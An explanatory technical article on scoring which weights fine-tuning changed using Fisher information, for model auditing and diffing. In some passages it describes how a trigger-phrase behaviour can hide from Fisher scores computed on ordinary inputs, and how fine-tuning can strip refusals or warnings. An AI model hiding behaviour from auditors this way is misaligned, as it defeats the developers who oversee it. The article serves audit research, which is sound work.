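# Using Fisher information to locate where fine-tuning changed a model

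## What does Fisher information measure, and what counts as locating a change?

Fisher information measures how strongly a probability distribution depends on its parameters. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it in the 1920s to describe how much can be learned from a set of observations about an unknown number, such as the average of a population. Machine-learning researchers also apply it to neural networks. A network that outputs probabilities defines a distribution whose parameters are the network's weights, so Fisher information measures how much the outputs shift when the weights move slightly. It might therefore help identify which of a model's billions of weights are responsible when a little further training changes its behaviour.

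A language model takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability that a model with weights θ gives to a continuation y after text x is written p_θ(y|x). Training uses gradients to adjust θ. The gradient of log p_θ(y|x) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that weight increases. Fine-tuning trains a base model further, usually on a narrower set of examples or with a reward for certain answers. The weight change, Δθ, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and is also called the task vector.

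Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compute the difference, Δθ, exactly. But Δθ is hard to interpret because it is a list of several billion small numbers, with nothing to show what effect each one had.

### From a weight change to a change in outputs

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

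The KL divergence is zero when two distributions p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) uses the prompt "She drank a cup of" as an illustration. In a simplified version, suppose that only "tea" and "coffee" can follow, that the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the fine-tuned model gives "tea" 0.6. The KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one is then 0.0204 nats, and in the opposite direction it is 0.0201 nats. The two directions generally give different values, but the values are nearly equal for small shifts.

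The Fisher matrix F predicts such numbers from the weight change. Let g stand for the gradient of log p_θ(y|x). Then

F = E_x E_y [g gᵀ], with y drawn from the model's own predictions p_θ(·|x).

To estimate the Fisher matrix, a researcher has the model write continuations of many texts, computes the gradient of each continuation's log-probability with respect to the weights, multiplies every pair of entries in that gradient, and averages the products over all the continuations. For a model with n weights, the matrix has n rows and n columns, and the diagonal entry F_ii is the average squared gradient for weight i.

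A Taylor expansion links Fisher information to KL divergence. Let D(Δθ) be the KL divergence between the outputs at θ and at θ + Δθ, averaged over the texts x.

- The constant term is zero, since a distribution does not diverge from itself.
- The linear term is −E[g]ᵀΔθ. Probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so Σ_y p ∇log p = Σ_y ∇p = ∇1 = 0, and this term vanishes too.
- The quadratic term is −½ Δθᵀ E[∇² log p] Δθ, where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating log p twice gives ∇²p/p − g gᵀ. The average of ∇²p/p is zero, again because probabilities add up to one, and that leaves −F.

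The two minus signs cancel, and the result is

D(Δθ) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

with an error that shrinks faster than the square of the change. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, give the same short proof for language models. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that the quadratic term is the same in both directions of the KL divergence, which explains why 0.0204 and 0.0201 lie so close together.

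The tea-and-coffee model can be used to check this approximation. Its single weight is the gap between the two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The Fisher information of that weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Moving tea from 0.5 to 0.6 requires changing the gap by 0.405, so the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.405² = 0.0206 nats, close to the true value of 0.0204. If fine-tuning had moved tea to 0.99 instead, the gap would have changed by 4.60 and the formula would have given 2.64 nats, well above the true value of 1.61. The approximation is accurate only for small changes in the weights, so it may well fail for a fine-tuned model that answers some prompts in a completely different way.

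A language model's output is sensitive to a weight only if the weight affects some logits more than others, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues show that the Fisher information of a weight, at a given point in a text, equals the variance of that weight's effect on the logits of the possible next tokens, with each token counted according to its probability. If "tea" and "coffee" are the only likely next tokens, a weight that raises both logits equally has Fisher information close to zero, even if it raises them a lot. A weight scores high only if it changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another.

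### Directions, and the texts behind the average

The effect of changing one weight usually depends on how other weights change, and the eigenvectors of F account for this. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, along which many weights can move at once in fixed proportions. Its eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in that direction, with a move of length ε shifting them by about ½λε² nats. A move of length 0.1 therefore shifts the outputs by about 0.5 nats when λ = 100, but only about 0.000005 nats when λ = 0.001. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the shift from any weight change is the sum of the shifts along each of them. Directions with large eigenvalues are usually called "stiff" and those with small ones "sloppy", as in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), a paper on simplifying fitted formulas.

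Nearly all directions in neural networks are sloppy. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of Fisher eigenvalues in typical deep networks are tiny, and that symmetries of the architecture make many of them exactly zero. In some networks, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. A large Δθ along sloppy directions can therefore leave behaviour almost unchanged, while a much smaller one along other directions can change it a good deal.

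A model's Fisher matrix depends on the reference inputs, the texts x over which the average is taken. These texts need no labels, because the model supplies the continuations, and *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes that in practice either the training data or any unlabelled data can serve. Zhang and colleagues used 800 mathematics problems with one response to each. This freedom is convenient, but a poor choice of texts can hide a change. For example, fine-tuning might plant a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. A weight that acts only when the phrase is present has a gradient of zero on every other text. If no reference input contains the phrase, the Fisher information of that weight is zero, and more computation on the same inputs will not reveal the change.

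### Why nobody computes the whole matrix

A model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes per entry, the matrix would take up 98 million terabytes, while the weights themselves take up 14 gigabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it would be enough, but that would still take about 49 million terabytes.

Some questions can be answered without the matrix. An auditor can find the total shift in outputs by running both models on the reference inputs and measuring the KL divergence directly. Multiplying a curvature matrix by one vector is also practical. According to Martens, such a product, for a close relative of F, takes about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) used just ten steps of an algorithm built on such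 products to roughly estimate the distribution of eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion parameters. The matrix there was the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and the paper presents its plot as only indicative. Listing the stiff directions individually, or inverting F, takes far more than ten products, so practical methods replace F with something smaller. They may keep only the diagonal, with one number per weight, or use a low-rank matrix or a compact formula for each layer. The diagonal takes the least computation and is the most popular choice, but it discards every interaction between weights.

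### Movement, sensitivity and cause

With a diagonal Fisher matrix, the predicted shift is the sum of one term per weight, ½F_iiΔθ_i², called the Fisher change score. For example, if a model has three weights, A, B and C, that do not interact, using only the diagonal leaves nothing out of the predicted shift.

| Weight | Sensitivity F | Change Δθ | Fisher change score ½FΔθ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
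| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| C | 25 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Ranking the weights by sensitivity puts A first, although it hardly moved. Ranking them by movement puts B first, although the outputs depend on it only weakly. C has the highest Fisher change score and accounts for 0.125 of the 0.175 nats, or 71 per cent.

C has the highest score, which takes both sensitivity and movement into account. But the score measures any kind of shift in outputs, and an auditor usually cares about one particular behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning made all the model's answers shorter and also removed the warnings from its answers about medicines, and that the change in C shortened the answers while the change in B removed the warnings. An auditor who wants to know why the warnings disappeared needs to find B, but the score ranks C first because shorter answers show up in every text and missing warnings in only a few.

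Different reference inputs would change the ranking. If medicine questions make up 4 per cent of the reference inputs and B has no effect on the rest, B's F of 1 is the average of 25 on the medicine questions and 0 elsewhere. Using only the medicine questions raises B's score from 0.045 to 1.125, which is nine times C's score if C is equally sensitive on all inputs. So a Fisher score can come close to measuring the behaviour of interest, but only if the auditor already suspects what that behaviour is and can collect texts that bring it out.

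Real models pose the same problem. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained coding models under looser and stricter rewards and subtracted the strict model's weights from the loose model's. The more of this difference they added, the more often the model wrote programs that exceeded their time or memory limits, even beyond the range between the two trained models. The difference as a whole affected this behaviour, but the experiment changed all the weights together, so it cannot show which ones mattered. To decide which layers to train, Pang and colleagues measured sensitivity in Llama models before any fine-tuning. In the smaller models, the scores were generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end. Because no weights had changed yet, these scores can at most show where a change would matter for the task, not what later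 fine-tuning did.

### Why an auditor would want a location

Model diffing is the comparison of two versions of a model to find what changed between them. In a 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team traces the idea to a group at OpenAI in 2018. Hubinger (2019) gives an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which presents model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts and suggests that an overseer could use it to follow a model's development during training. The Anthropic post draws an analogy with software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. The analogy is appealing if fine-tuning changes little of the model, and the post cites several results suggesting that it does. However, a changed weight can't be read the way a changed line of code can.

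*Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing as a search for hidden objectives and rare bad behaviour. Ordinary evaluations are poorly suited to this because, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out, a benchmark detects only what its designers thought to measure. Most diffing methods instead compare two models' outputs or internal activations and describe the differences in words, but they can also miss the main change. In one case from *Simple LLM Baselines*, fine-tuning had made a Gemma model assume that its user was a woman. Both methods in the comparison missed this and reported real differences that were side effects of the training.

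Knowing where in the weights a change lies is useful when fine-tuning taught the model something worth keeping as well as something unwanted, because the developer would then like to undo one part of Δθ and leave the rest. A developer who only wants to remove a bad fine-tuned model can go back to the base model. Researchers can also use the location to decide where to apply slower, more detailed methods of interpretation. Fisher scores are also useful to an auditor with no particular suspicion, because they require the two sets of weights and some texts, but no description of the behaviour.

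### How to test a claim about location

A ranking of weights is a hypothesis, and it can fail in several ways. The least demanding test is whether F predicts damage. A researcher computes F on texts that exercise an existing ability, uses it to predict how much a weight change will harm that ability, and compares the prediction with the measured loss. A match supports the claim that F measures sensitivity, but it does not connect any weight to a new behaviour.

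Grafting and reverting do make that connection, by editing the weights and running the model. Let m be a mask with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other. Grafting adds only the selected changes to the base model, which gives θ_base + m⊙Δθ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Reverting removes the selected changes from the fine-tuned model, which gives θ_fine-tuned − m⊙Δθ. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, attach a number to each. With A for accuracy,

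recovery = [A(grafted) − A(base)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(base)]

necessity = A(fine-tuned) − A(reverted)

High recovery means that the selected changes produce much of the improvement when grafted onto the base model, while high necessity means that the fine-tuned model loses performance when they are reverted. Changes can have high recovery even when they are not necessary. In an image classifier that Liao and colleagues fine-tuned on financial charts, reverting one group of attention weights did not reduce accuracy, but grafting the same group recovered 81 per cent of the gain. Other weights could compensate for the reverted ones. A small drop after reverting is therefore poor evidence that the reverted weights did not contribute to the improvement, and an audit that checks whether a developer has removed a dangerous capability should not rely on it.

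Both edits produce a hybrid model that was never trained as a whole, and its behaviour can depend on how the old and new parts interact. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) refines the procedure by using fine-tuned components only at chosen token positions, such as the first mention of a name, so that where a change acts in the network can be tested separately from where it acts in the text.

Testing every component in this way takes a lot of compute. *Weight Patching* (2026) swaps fine-tuned components into a base model one at a time, but reports that an exhaustive search over single neurons is infeasible. It therefore shortlists neurons with a faster estimate, essentially the gradient of a chosen behaviour measure multiplied by the weight change, and uses the exact swap to check only the top candidates. A Fisher change score could also produce this shortlist, but it would cover the whole output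 distribution, whereas the estimate in *Weight Patching* covers one behaviour chosen in advance.

Grafting and reverting results mean little without a random-mask control, which makes the same edit to an equally large set of weights chosen at random. Random sets often do well. On the financial charts, they recovered about 55 per cent of the improvement in loss (the penalty that training minimises), against 75 per cent for the attention weights that Liao and colleagues selected. Without the control, the 75 per cent would have looked far more impressive. The random set also has to match the selected one closely. Liao and colleagues drew the same number of weights from each layer but did not match the size of the changes, so some of the remaining advantage could come from the selected weights having moved further.

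The strictest test compares the answer with a known location, which requires someone to plant the change or fault. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a damaged copy of a model in which the fault lay in a single matrix. A language model analysed the copy, identified that matrix, and proposed a repair that capped the values in it and in 19 others. Capping only the identified matrix brought the copy close to the base model's accuracy on 200 held-out problems, while capping only the other 19 left it broken. Locating the fault correctly led directly to a repair that did not restore any of the original values. But a fault confined to one matrix is much easier to locate than a behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning has spread over many layers, where there may be no single right answer to compare with.

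## How is each changed weight given a Fisher score?

The Fisher change score, ½F_iiΔθ_i², comes from two older methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses Fisher information to keep a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. Optimal Brain Damage uses second derivatives to choose which weights to delete. Both multiply a weight's sensitivity by the square of a change in that weight, but they measure sensitivity on different models and data, so their scores can mean different things.

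### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that trains on one task and then on another usually loses much of its skill at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC to reduce it. EWC adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

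Here θ_old holds the weights after the old task, F is computed from the old task's data at those weights, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on the more sensitive weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Networks trained without a penalty forgot the earlier tasks. Pulling equally hard on every weight reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the networks learned the new task and could still do the old ones.

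Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, uses F_ii as a proxy for how much each weight matters to the old task. This is one argument for penalizing changes to weights with large entries more heavily.

The other argument is Bayesian. It treats the weights as unknown quantities and looks for the values that are most probable given all the data. If the old and new data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

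log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task, so the second contains everything learned from the old data. The distribution in the second term is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ_old, and EWC uses F_ii as the precision (one divided by the variance) for weight i. Minus the logarithm of this curve is ½ Σ F_ii (θ_i − θ_old,i)² plus a constant, which is the EWC penalty with λ = 1. Strictly, the precision also grows with the number of old examples, but in practice λ absorbs that factor. If a weight has a precision of 100, its standard deviation is 0.1. Moving it 0.3 from its old value, or three standard deviations, adds ½ × 100 × 0.3² = 4.5 to the penalty.

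A researcher can compute this penalty after training, even for a model that was fine-tuned without it, by setting θ_old to the base weights. Each term of the sum, without λ, is a Fisher change score, and the largest scores mark the changes estimated to raise the old task's loss the most.

*MixSD* (2026) applies this idea to whole models. The study fine-tuned Qwen3 language models on invented facts, made-up arithmetic operations and trivia questions, then measured how much accuracy they lost on five general benchmarks. It computed F at the base model from 979 examples drawn from the same benchmarks. The squared length of Δθ correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy, at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. A Fisher-based ratio correlated more strongly, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. This ratio is ΣF_iiΔθ_i² divided by the squared length of Δθ and by the average F_ii,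 so it measures whether a change fell mainly on sensitive weights, regardless of its size. These correlations compare whole models, so they don't test whether the highest-scoring weights in any one model caused its losses.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher more directly by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. The network tolerated noise better when sensitive weights received less of it, which supports using F_ii as a measure of importance. But noise confined to weights that the Fisher estimate marked as irrelevant did as much harm as noise spread according to the inverse of the Fisher, when it should have done none. A low score is therefore less reliable evidence about a weight's importance than a high score.

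### From deleting a weight to restoring it

Optimal Brain Damage dates from around 1990, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, looked for weights that they could remove from a digit-recognition network with little effect on its error E. Deleting each weight in turn and re-measuring E would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect with a Taylor expansion. For a change δ in the weights,

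δE = Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δ_i δ_j + higher-order terms,

where g holds the first derivatives of E and h the second derivatives. Three approximations shorten this:

- Training has reached a minimum of E, so every g_i is zero and the first sum disappears.
- Weights do not interact, which removes the sum over pairs.
- E is close to quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms.

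The remaining term is ½ Σ h_ii δ_i². Deleting weight i sets δ_i = −θ_i, which increases the loss by an estimated ½ h_ii θ_i². Le Cun and colleagues call this estimate the weight's saliency.

In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) apply the same expansion to fine-tuning, but they set a fine-tuned weight back to its base value instead of setting it to zero. The weight then changes by −Δθ_i, and the estimated change in loss is ½ h_ii Δθ_i². Replacing the second derivative h_ii with F_ii gives the Fisher change score. Their method, Fast Fisher Grafting, uses a version of this score to keep only the highest-scoring changes.

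The score needs fewer assumptions if it estimates KL divergence instead of a loss, because the first-order term of the KL divergence is zero at any model, however well trained. The first-order term of a loss can be nonzero. In particular, the base model is not at a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, since fine-tuning lowers that loss.

Le Cun and colleagues tested how far the other two approximations hold on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights. The sum of the saliencies matched the actual rise in error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 per cent, after which interactions between weights and higher-order terms made the two diverge. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first still raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes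 the wrong weights. Their own method includes the interactions between weights.

Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix can make the total score too high or too low. Suppose that two weights have exactly the same effect on the output, and that every entry of their 2 × 2 Fisher matrix is 100. If fine-tuning raises one weight by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the output does not change, yet each weight scores ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. If fine-tuning raises both by 0.1, the full matrix predicts a shift of 2 nats, but the two scores still add up to 1.

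Scale is less of a problem for the change score than for F_ii alone. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, object that rescaling neighbouring layers can alter the Fisher information without changing the output. Doubling a weight in this way halves its gradient, which divides F_ii by four. But if both models are rescaled in the same way, doubling also multiplies Δθ_i² by four, so the change score, F_ii Δθ_i², stays the same.

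### Which model, and which texts?

EWC measures sensitivity at the old weights, which in an audit are the base model's, and Optimal Brain Damage measures it at the trained weights, which are the fine-tuned model's. A Fisher matrix computed at the base model estimates the effect of copying one changed weight into that model. A Fisher matrix computed at the fine-tuned model estimates the effect of restoring one changed weight to its base value. Both estimates cover only the model's outputs on the reference inputs.

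| Fisher computed at | Reference inputs | Question answered for each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Old task | How far would this change alone move the base model's outputs on work it could already do? |
| Base model | New task | How far would this change alone move the base model's outputs on the new task? |
| Fine-tuned model | New task | How far would undoing this change alone move the fine-tuned model's outputs on the new task? |
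| Fine-tuned model | Prompts that bring out the behaviour of concern | How far would undoing this change alone move the fine-tuned model's outputs on those prompts? |

Whether the score uses the base or the fine-tuned model's Fisher information matters mainly for large changes. In the tea-and-coffee model, raising the probability of "tea" from 0.5 to 0.99 scored 2.64 nats with the base model's Fisher information, against an actual divergence of 1.61. The fine-tuned model's Fisher information is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which gives a score of 0.10 nats, about 25 times smaller. The actual divergence from the fine-tuned model to the base model is 0.64. A change that made the model almost certain of its answer can therefore look negligible when scored with the fine-tuned model's Fisher information. When fine-tuning makes a very rare answer common, the base model's Fisher information is the one close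 to zero. Computing both scores is a simple safeguard, because a large gap between them is a sign that the quadratic approximation is no longer accurate.

*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the Fisher values of a small vision model during fine-tuning on four image tasks. The average size of these values changed by 0.10 to 0.17 per cent between consecutive measurements, but their distribution over the weights kept drifting. Small changes can add up over a whole run, so these results only weakly support using the base model's Fisher matrix in place of the fine-tuned model's.

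Old-task inputs are often hard to get because developers seldom release a base model's training data. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on Lithuanian text and wanted it to keep its English abilities. Without the original training data, they computed F from MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions in 57 subjects. EWC preserved English performance on all seven of their benchmarks, though they acknowledge that using MMLU this way still needs a theoretical justification. The result is encouraging for academic knowledge, but it is no reason to expect that MMLU would identify the weights behind other behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests.

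The set of possible answers can also be too narrow. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained networks on one pair of digits after another. EWC scored 98.6 per cent when the network was told which pair an image came from, but failed completely when the network had to choose among all ten digits. The first Fisher matrix covered only the choice between the first two digits, so it did not measure changes that would later make the network mistake those digits for others. This probably contributed to the failure.

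### Size without direction

F_ii and Δθ_i² are never negative, so neither is the score. It estimates how far the outputs moved, but not in which direction. Lowering the probability of "tea" from 0.5 to 0.4 gives the same 0.0206 nats as raising it to 0.6. Likewise, a change that adds medical warnings to a model's answers can get the same score as one that removes them.

Figures from *MixSD* show that a higher total Fisher change score can accompany less forgetting. In the model with 4 billion weights, trained on the smaller set of invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average benchmark accuracy by 39.4 points. Fine-tuning on targets written largely in the model's own words lowered it by only 8.4. The total Fisher change score is proportional to the reported ratio times the squared length of Δθ, which is 27.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.5 for the second method. Perhaps many of the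 second model's outputs changed in ways that did not make the answers wrong, though the quadratic approximation may also have failed.

An auditor who cares about direction can use a signed score, like the one that *Weight Patching* uses to shortlist neurons. Let b(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of concern, such as the log-probability that the model gives a warning when asked about a medicine. The signed first-order score of weight i is

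(∂b/∂θ_i) × Δθ_i.

The sum of these scores over all weights approximates b(fine-tuned) − b(base). Each score is a first-order term of the kind that Optimal Brain Damage drops. Lan and colleagues developed the score for single training steps, using the training loss as b.

The earlier example had three changed weights, A, B and C, in a model that had begun to give shorter answers and had stopped giving warnings. Adding a gradient for the log-probability of a warning gives:

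| Weight | Change Δθ | Fisher change score | Gradient of b | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.005 | +4 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.045 | −3 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.125 | +1 | +0.10 |

The signed scores add up to −0.76, so the estimated probability of a warning falls to e^(−0.76), or 47 per cent, of its former value. B causes this fall. C has the highest Fisher change score, but it made warnings slightly more likely, so reverting it would make them even less likely.

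To locate where fine-tuning changed a model, the gradient must be multiplied by the weight change. The gradient alone locates weights that could change a behaviour, whether or not fine-tuning moved them. *Imprint Reader* (2026), for example, uses the gradient of a target behaviour to choose which rows of a model's weight matrices to edit.

The main weakness of the signed score is that a gradient is accurate only near the weights where it is computed. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "tea" from 0.5 to 0.99, its log-probability rises by 0.68. The gradient at the base model predicts a rise of 2.30, which would put the probability at 5, and the gradient at the fine-tuned model predicts 0.05. Lan and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of a step, counting the midpoint four times as heavily as each end. In this example, the average predicts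 a rise of 0.67. The path between the two models affects each weight's share of the total change in b, but not the total itself. An auditor who averages along a straight line may therefore assign credit differently from one who has the checkpoints saved during training.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extend the score from single weights to directions, apply it to individual examples and add a second-order term. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their overall loss distinguished only digit positions. Grouping them by the loss change along each direction also picked out the skill of carrying a digit. The second-order term made little difference between neighbouring checkpoints, but it could matter more between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which may be much further apart.

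The sign of a single weight's score is also noisy. In the image classifiers that Lan and colleagues studied, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights with any effect helped reduce the loss at a typical training step. Sums over a row, matrix or layer are easier to interpret, although large positive and negative scores can cancel out.

### The procedure

The following steps compute both scores for two language models with the same architecture.

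1. **Compute the weight change.** Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights in 32-bit precision. If the developer used LoRA, which trains two thin matrices A and B for each weight matrix, multiply them to obtain ΔW = AB, as in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026), and include any scaling factor.
2. **Choose the question.** Pick a row of the table above, which fixes the model and the reference inputs. About 1,000 texts is a common number: *MixSD* used 979, and *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts stored in a model, used 1,000 questions from MMLU.
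3. **Choose the continuations.** Sample them from the chosen model to estimate the true Fisher, or take fixed answers from a dataset for the empirical Fisher. *MixSD* and *FisherEdit* both do the latter. Developers who kept the state of the Adam optimiser can try its running average of squared gradients instead, which worked about as well as a computed Fisher for EWC in *Fishers for Free?* (2025). The choice of estimator can affect the ranking.
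4. **Process one text at a time.** Add up the log-probabilities of the continuation's tokens, leaving out the prompt, and backpropagate to get one gradient per weight. Convert the gradients to 32-bit numbers before squaring them, because very small squares can round to zero in 16-bit formats. Add the squares to a running total. Van de Ven found that popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. If two texts have gradients of +3 and −3, that gives zero, while the correct average of the squares is 9.
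5. **Compute the Fisher change scores.** Divide the running total by the number of texts to get F_ii, then calculate ½F_iiΔθ_i² for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, F_ii takes up 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Add up the scores by row, matrix and layer.
6. **Check the total.** Measure the KL divergence between the two models on the same reference inputs, starting from the model used for F. With continuations y sampled from that model, this is the average of its log-probability for y minus the other model's. If the scores add up to something very different, then interactions, large changes or the choice of estimator have distorted them, and the ranking deserves less trust.
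7. **Add the signed scores.** If there is a behaviour to measure, define b and compute its gradient at the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and the midpoint between them. Average the three gradients with weights of 1/6 for each end and 4/6 for the midpoint, and multiply each entry by Δθ_i. The sum should be close to the measured change in b. If it isn't, divide the line between the models into shorter segments and repeat the calculation on each.

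## How far does the answer depend on how the Fisher matrix is computed?

Researchers computing a diagonal Fisher matrix have to decide which answers to take gradients of and whether to square the gradients before or after averaging them. They can also skip the computation and reuse a similar quantity that the Adam optimiser stores during training. These choices can change both the size of the scores and the ranking of the weights. Keeping only the diagonal drops interactions between weights and makes the result depend on the coordinates used to describe them.

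### Five versions of the diagonal

Papers that use EWC rarely explain how they computed F, and public code contains several versions. Van de Ven compared five of them on image classifiers:

- Exact: for every training image, compute one gradient per possible class, square each, and average the squares using the model's own class probabilities.
- Exact on a subsample: do the same for 500 random images.
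- Sampled labels: for every image, draw one class from the model's predictions and square only that gradient.
- Empirical: for every image, square only the gradient for the correct class.
- Batched empirical: combine the correct-class gradients of 128 images and square the result.

The first three estimate the true Fisher. The fourth is the empirical Fisher, and the fifth roughly approximates it. Van de Ven thinks the fifth is probably the most widely used version in continual learning.

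Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (small photographs) each divide ten classes into five tasks of two classes. The networks learned the tasks one after another, with a separate output layer for each task, and were then tested on all five. The table shows average accuracy over 30 runs, using the best penalty strength λ for each version.

| Version | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
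|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched empirical | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On CIFAR-10, every version gained at least 13 points over training without a penalty, and the best and worst versions were only 1.6 points apart. Van de Ven considers the exact version's advantage substantial, but the standard errors are 0.65 and 0.77 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. Computing the Fisher matrix from 500 images worked almost as well as using the full training set, which is the more useful result for a researcher with little computing time.

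The best penalty strength, λ, differed much more between the versions. On Split MNIST, it was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. Most software averages the gradients in a batch before they are squared. If 128 gradients mostly cancel, the square of their average is about 128 times smaller than the average of their squares, which would explain at least part of the difference. In EWC, tuning λ compensates for such errors of scale. A Fisher change score has no λ, so a score that should be in nats could be a hundred times too small. If every score were off by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, but the error would invalidate any comparison with the measured KL divergence.

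These experiments measured forgetting and did not compare which weights each version ranked highest. A penalty can protect an old task even if it misranks many weights, as long as it keeps enough of the important ones from changing much. The similar accuracies are therefore only weak evidence that the five versions would locate a change in the same weights.

### Fixed answers and sampled answers

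Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argued in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not an estimate of the true Fisher from data, because it uses labels from a dataset and the definition of Fisher information requires labels drawn from the model. The term is also confusing because some statisticians use it for what machine-learning researchers call the true Fisher on a finite set of inputs.

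A prompt with two possible answers shows the difference. Suppose that the dataset labels the first answer as correct and the model gives it probability p. Let z be the gap between the two logits. When z rises, the log-probability of the first answer changes at the rate 1 − p and that of the second at the rate −p. The empirical Fisher of z uses only the labelled answer, which gives (1 − p)². The true Fisher averages over both answers:

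p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Probability p of the labelled answer | Empirical Fisher (1 − p)² | True Fisher p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |

The true Fisher is highest when the model gives both answers equal probability, and it falls as the model becomes confident of either one. The empirical Fisher keeps rising as the labelled answer becomes less likely. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of the labelled answer from 0.99 to 0.1, the empirical Fisher grows 8,100-fold and the true Fisher about ninefold.

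This matters to an auditor who computes both models' Fisher matrices on the same fixed answers. Suppose the answers are refusals and fine-tuning has made the model stop refusing. The empirical Fisher will then rise steeply for every weight that affects those answers, mostly because the refusals have become unlikely. A study of broken refusals, discussed later, relies on an empirical Fisher and has the same problem.

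Choosing between the true and empirical Fisher can also reverse the ranking of two weights within one model. Suppose weight P affects only a prompt where the labelled answer has probability 0.99, and weight Q affects only a prompt where it has probability 0.1. Suppose also that a small change in P moves the logit gap on its prompt five times as far as the same change in Q does on its own. Fisher information grows with the square of that effect, so P's true Fisher is 25 × 0.0099 = 0.2475, and Q's is 0.09. The empirical values are 0.0025 for P and 0.81 for Q. If both weights moved equally far in fine-tuning, the true Fisher ranks P first and the empirical Fisher ranks Q first.

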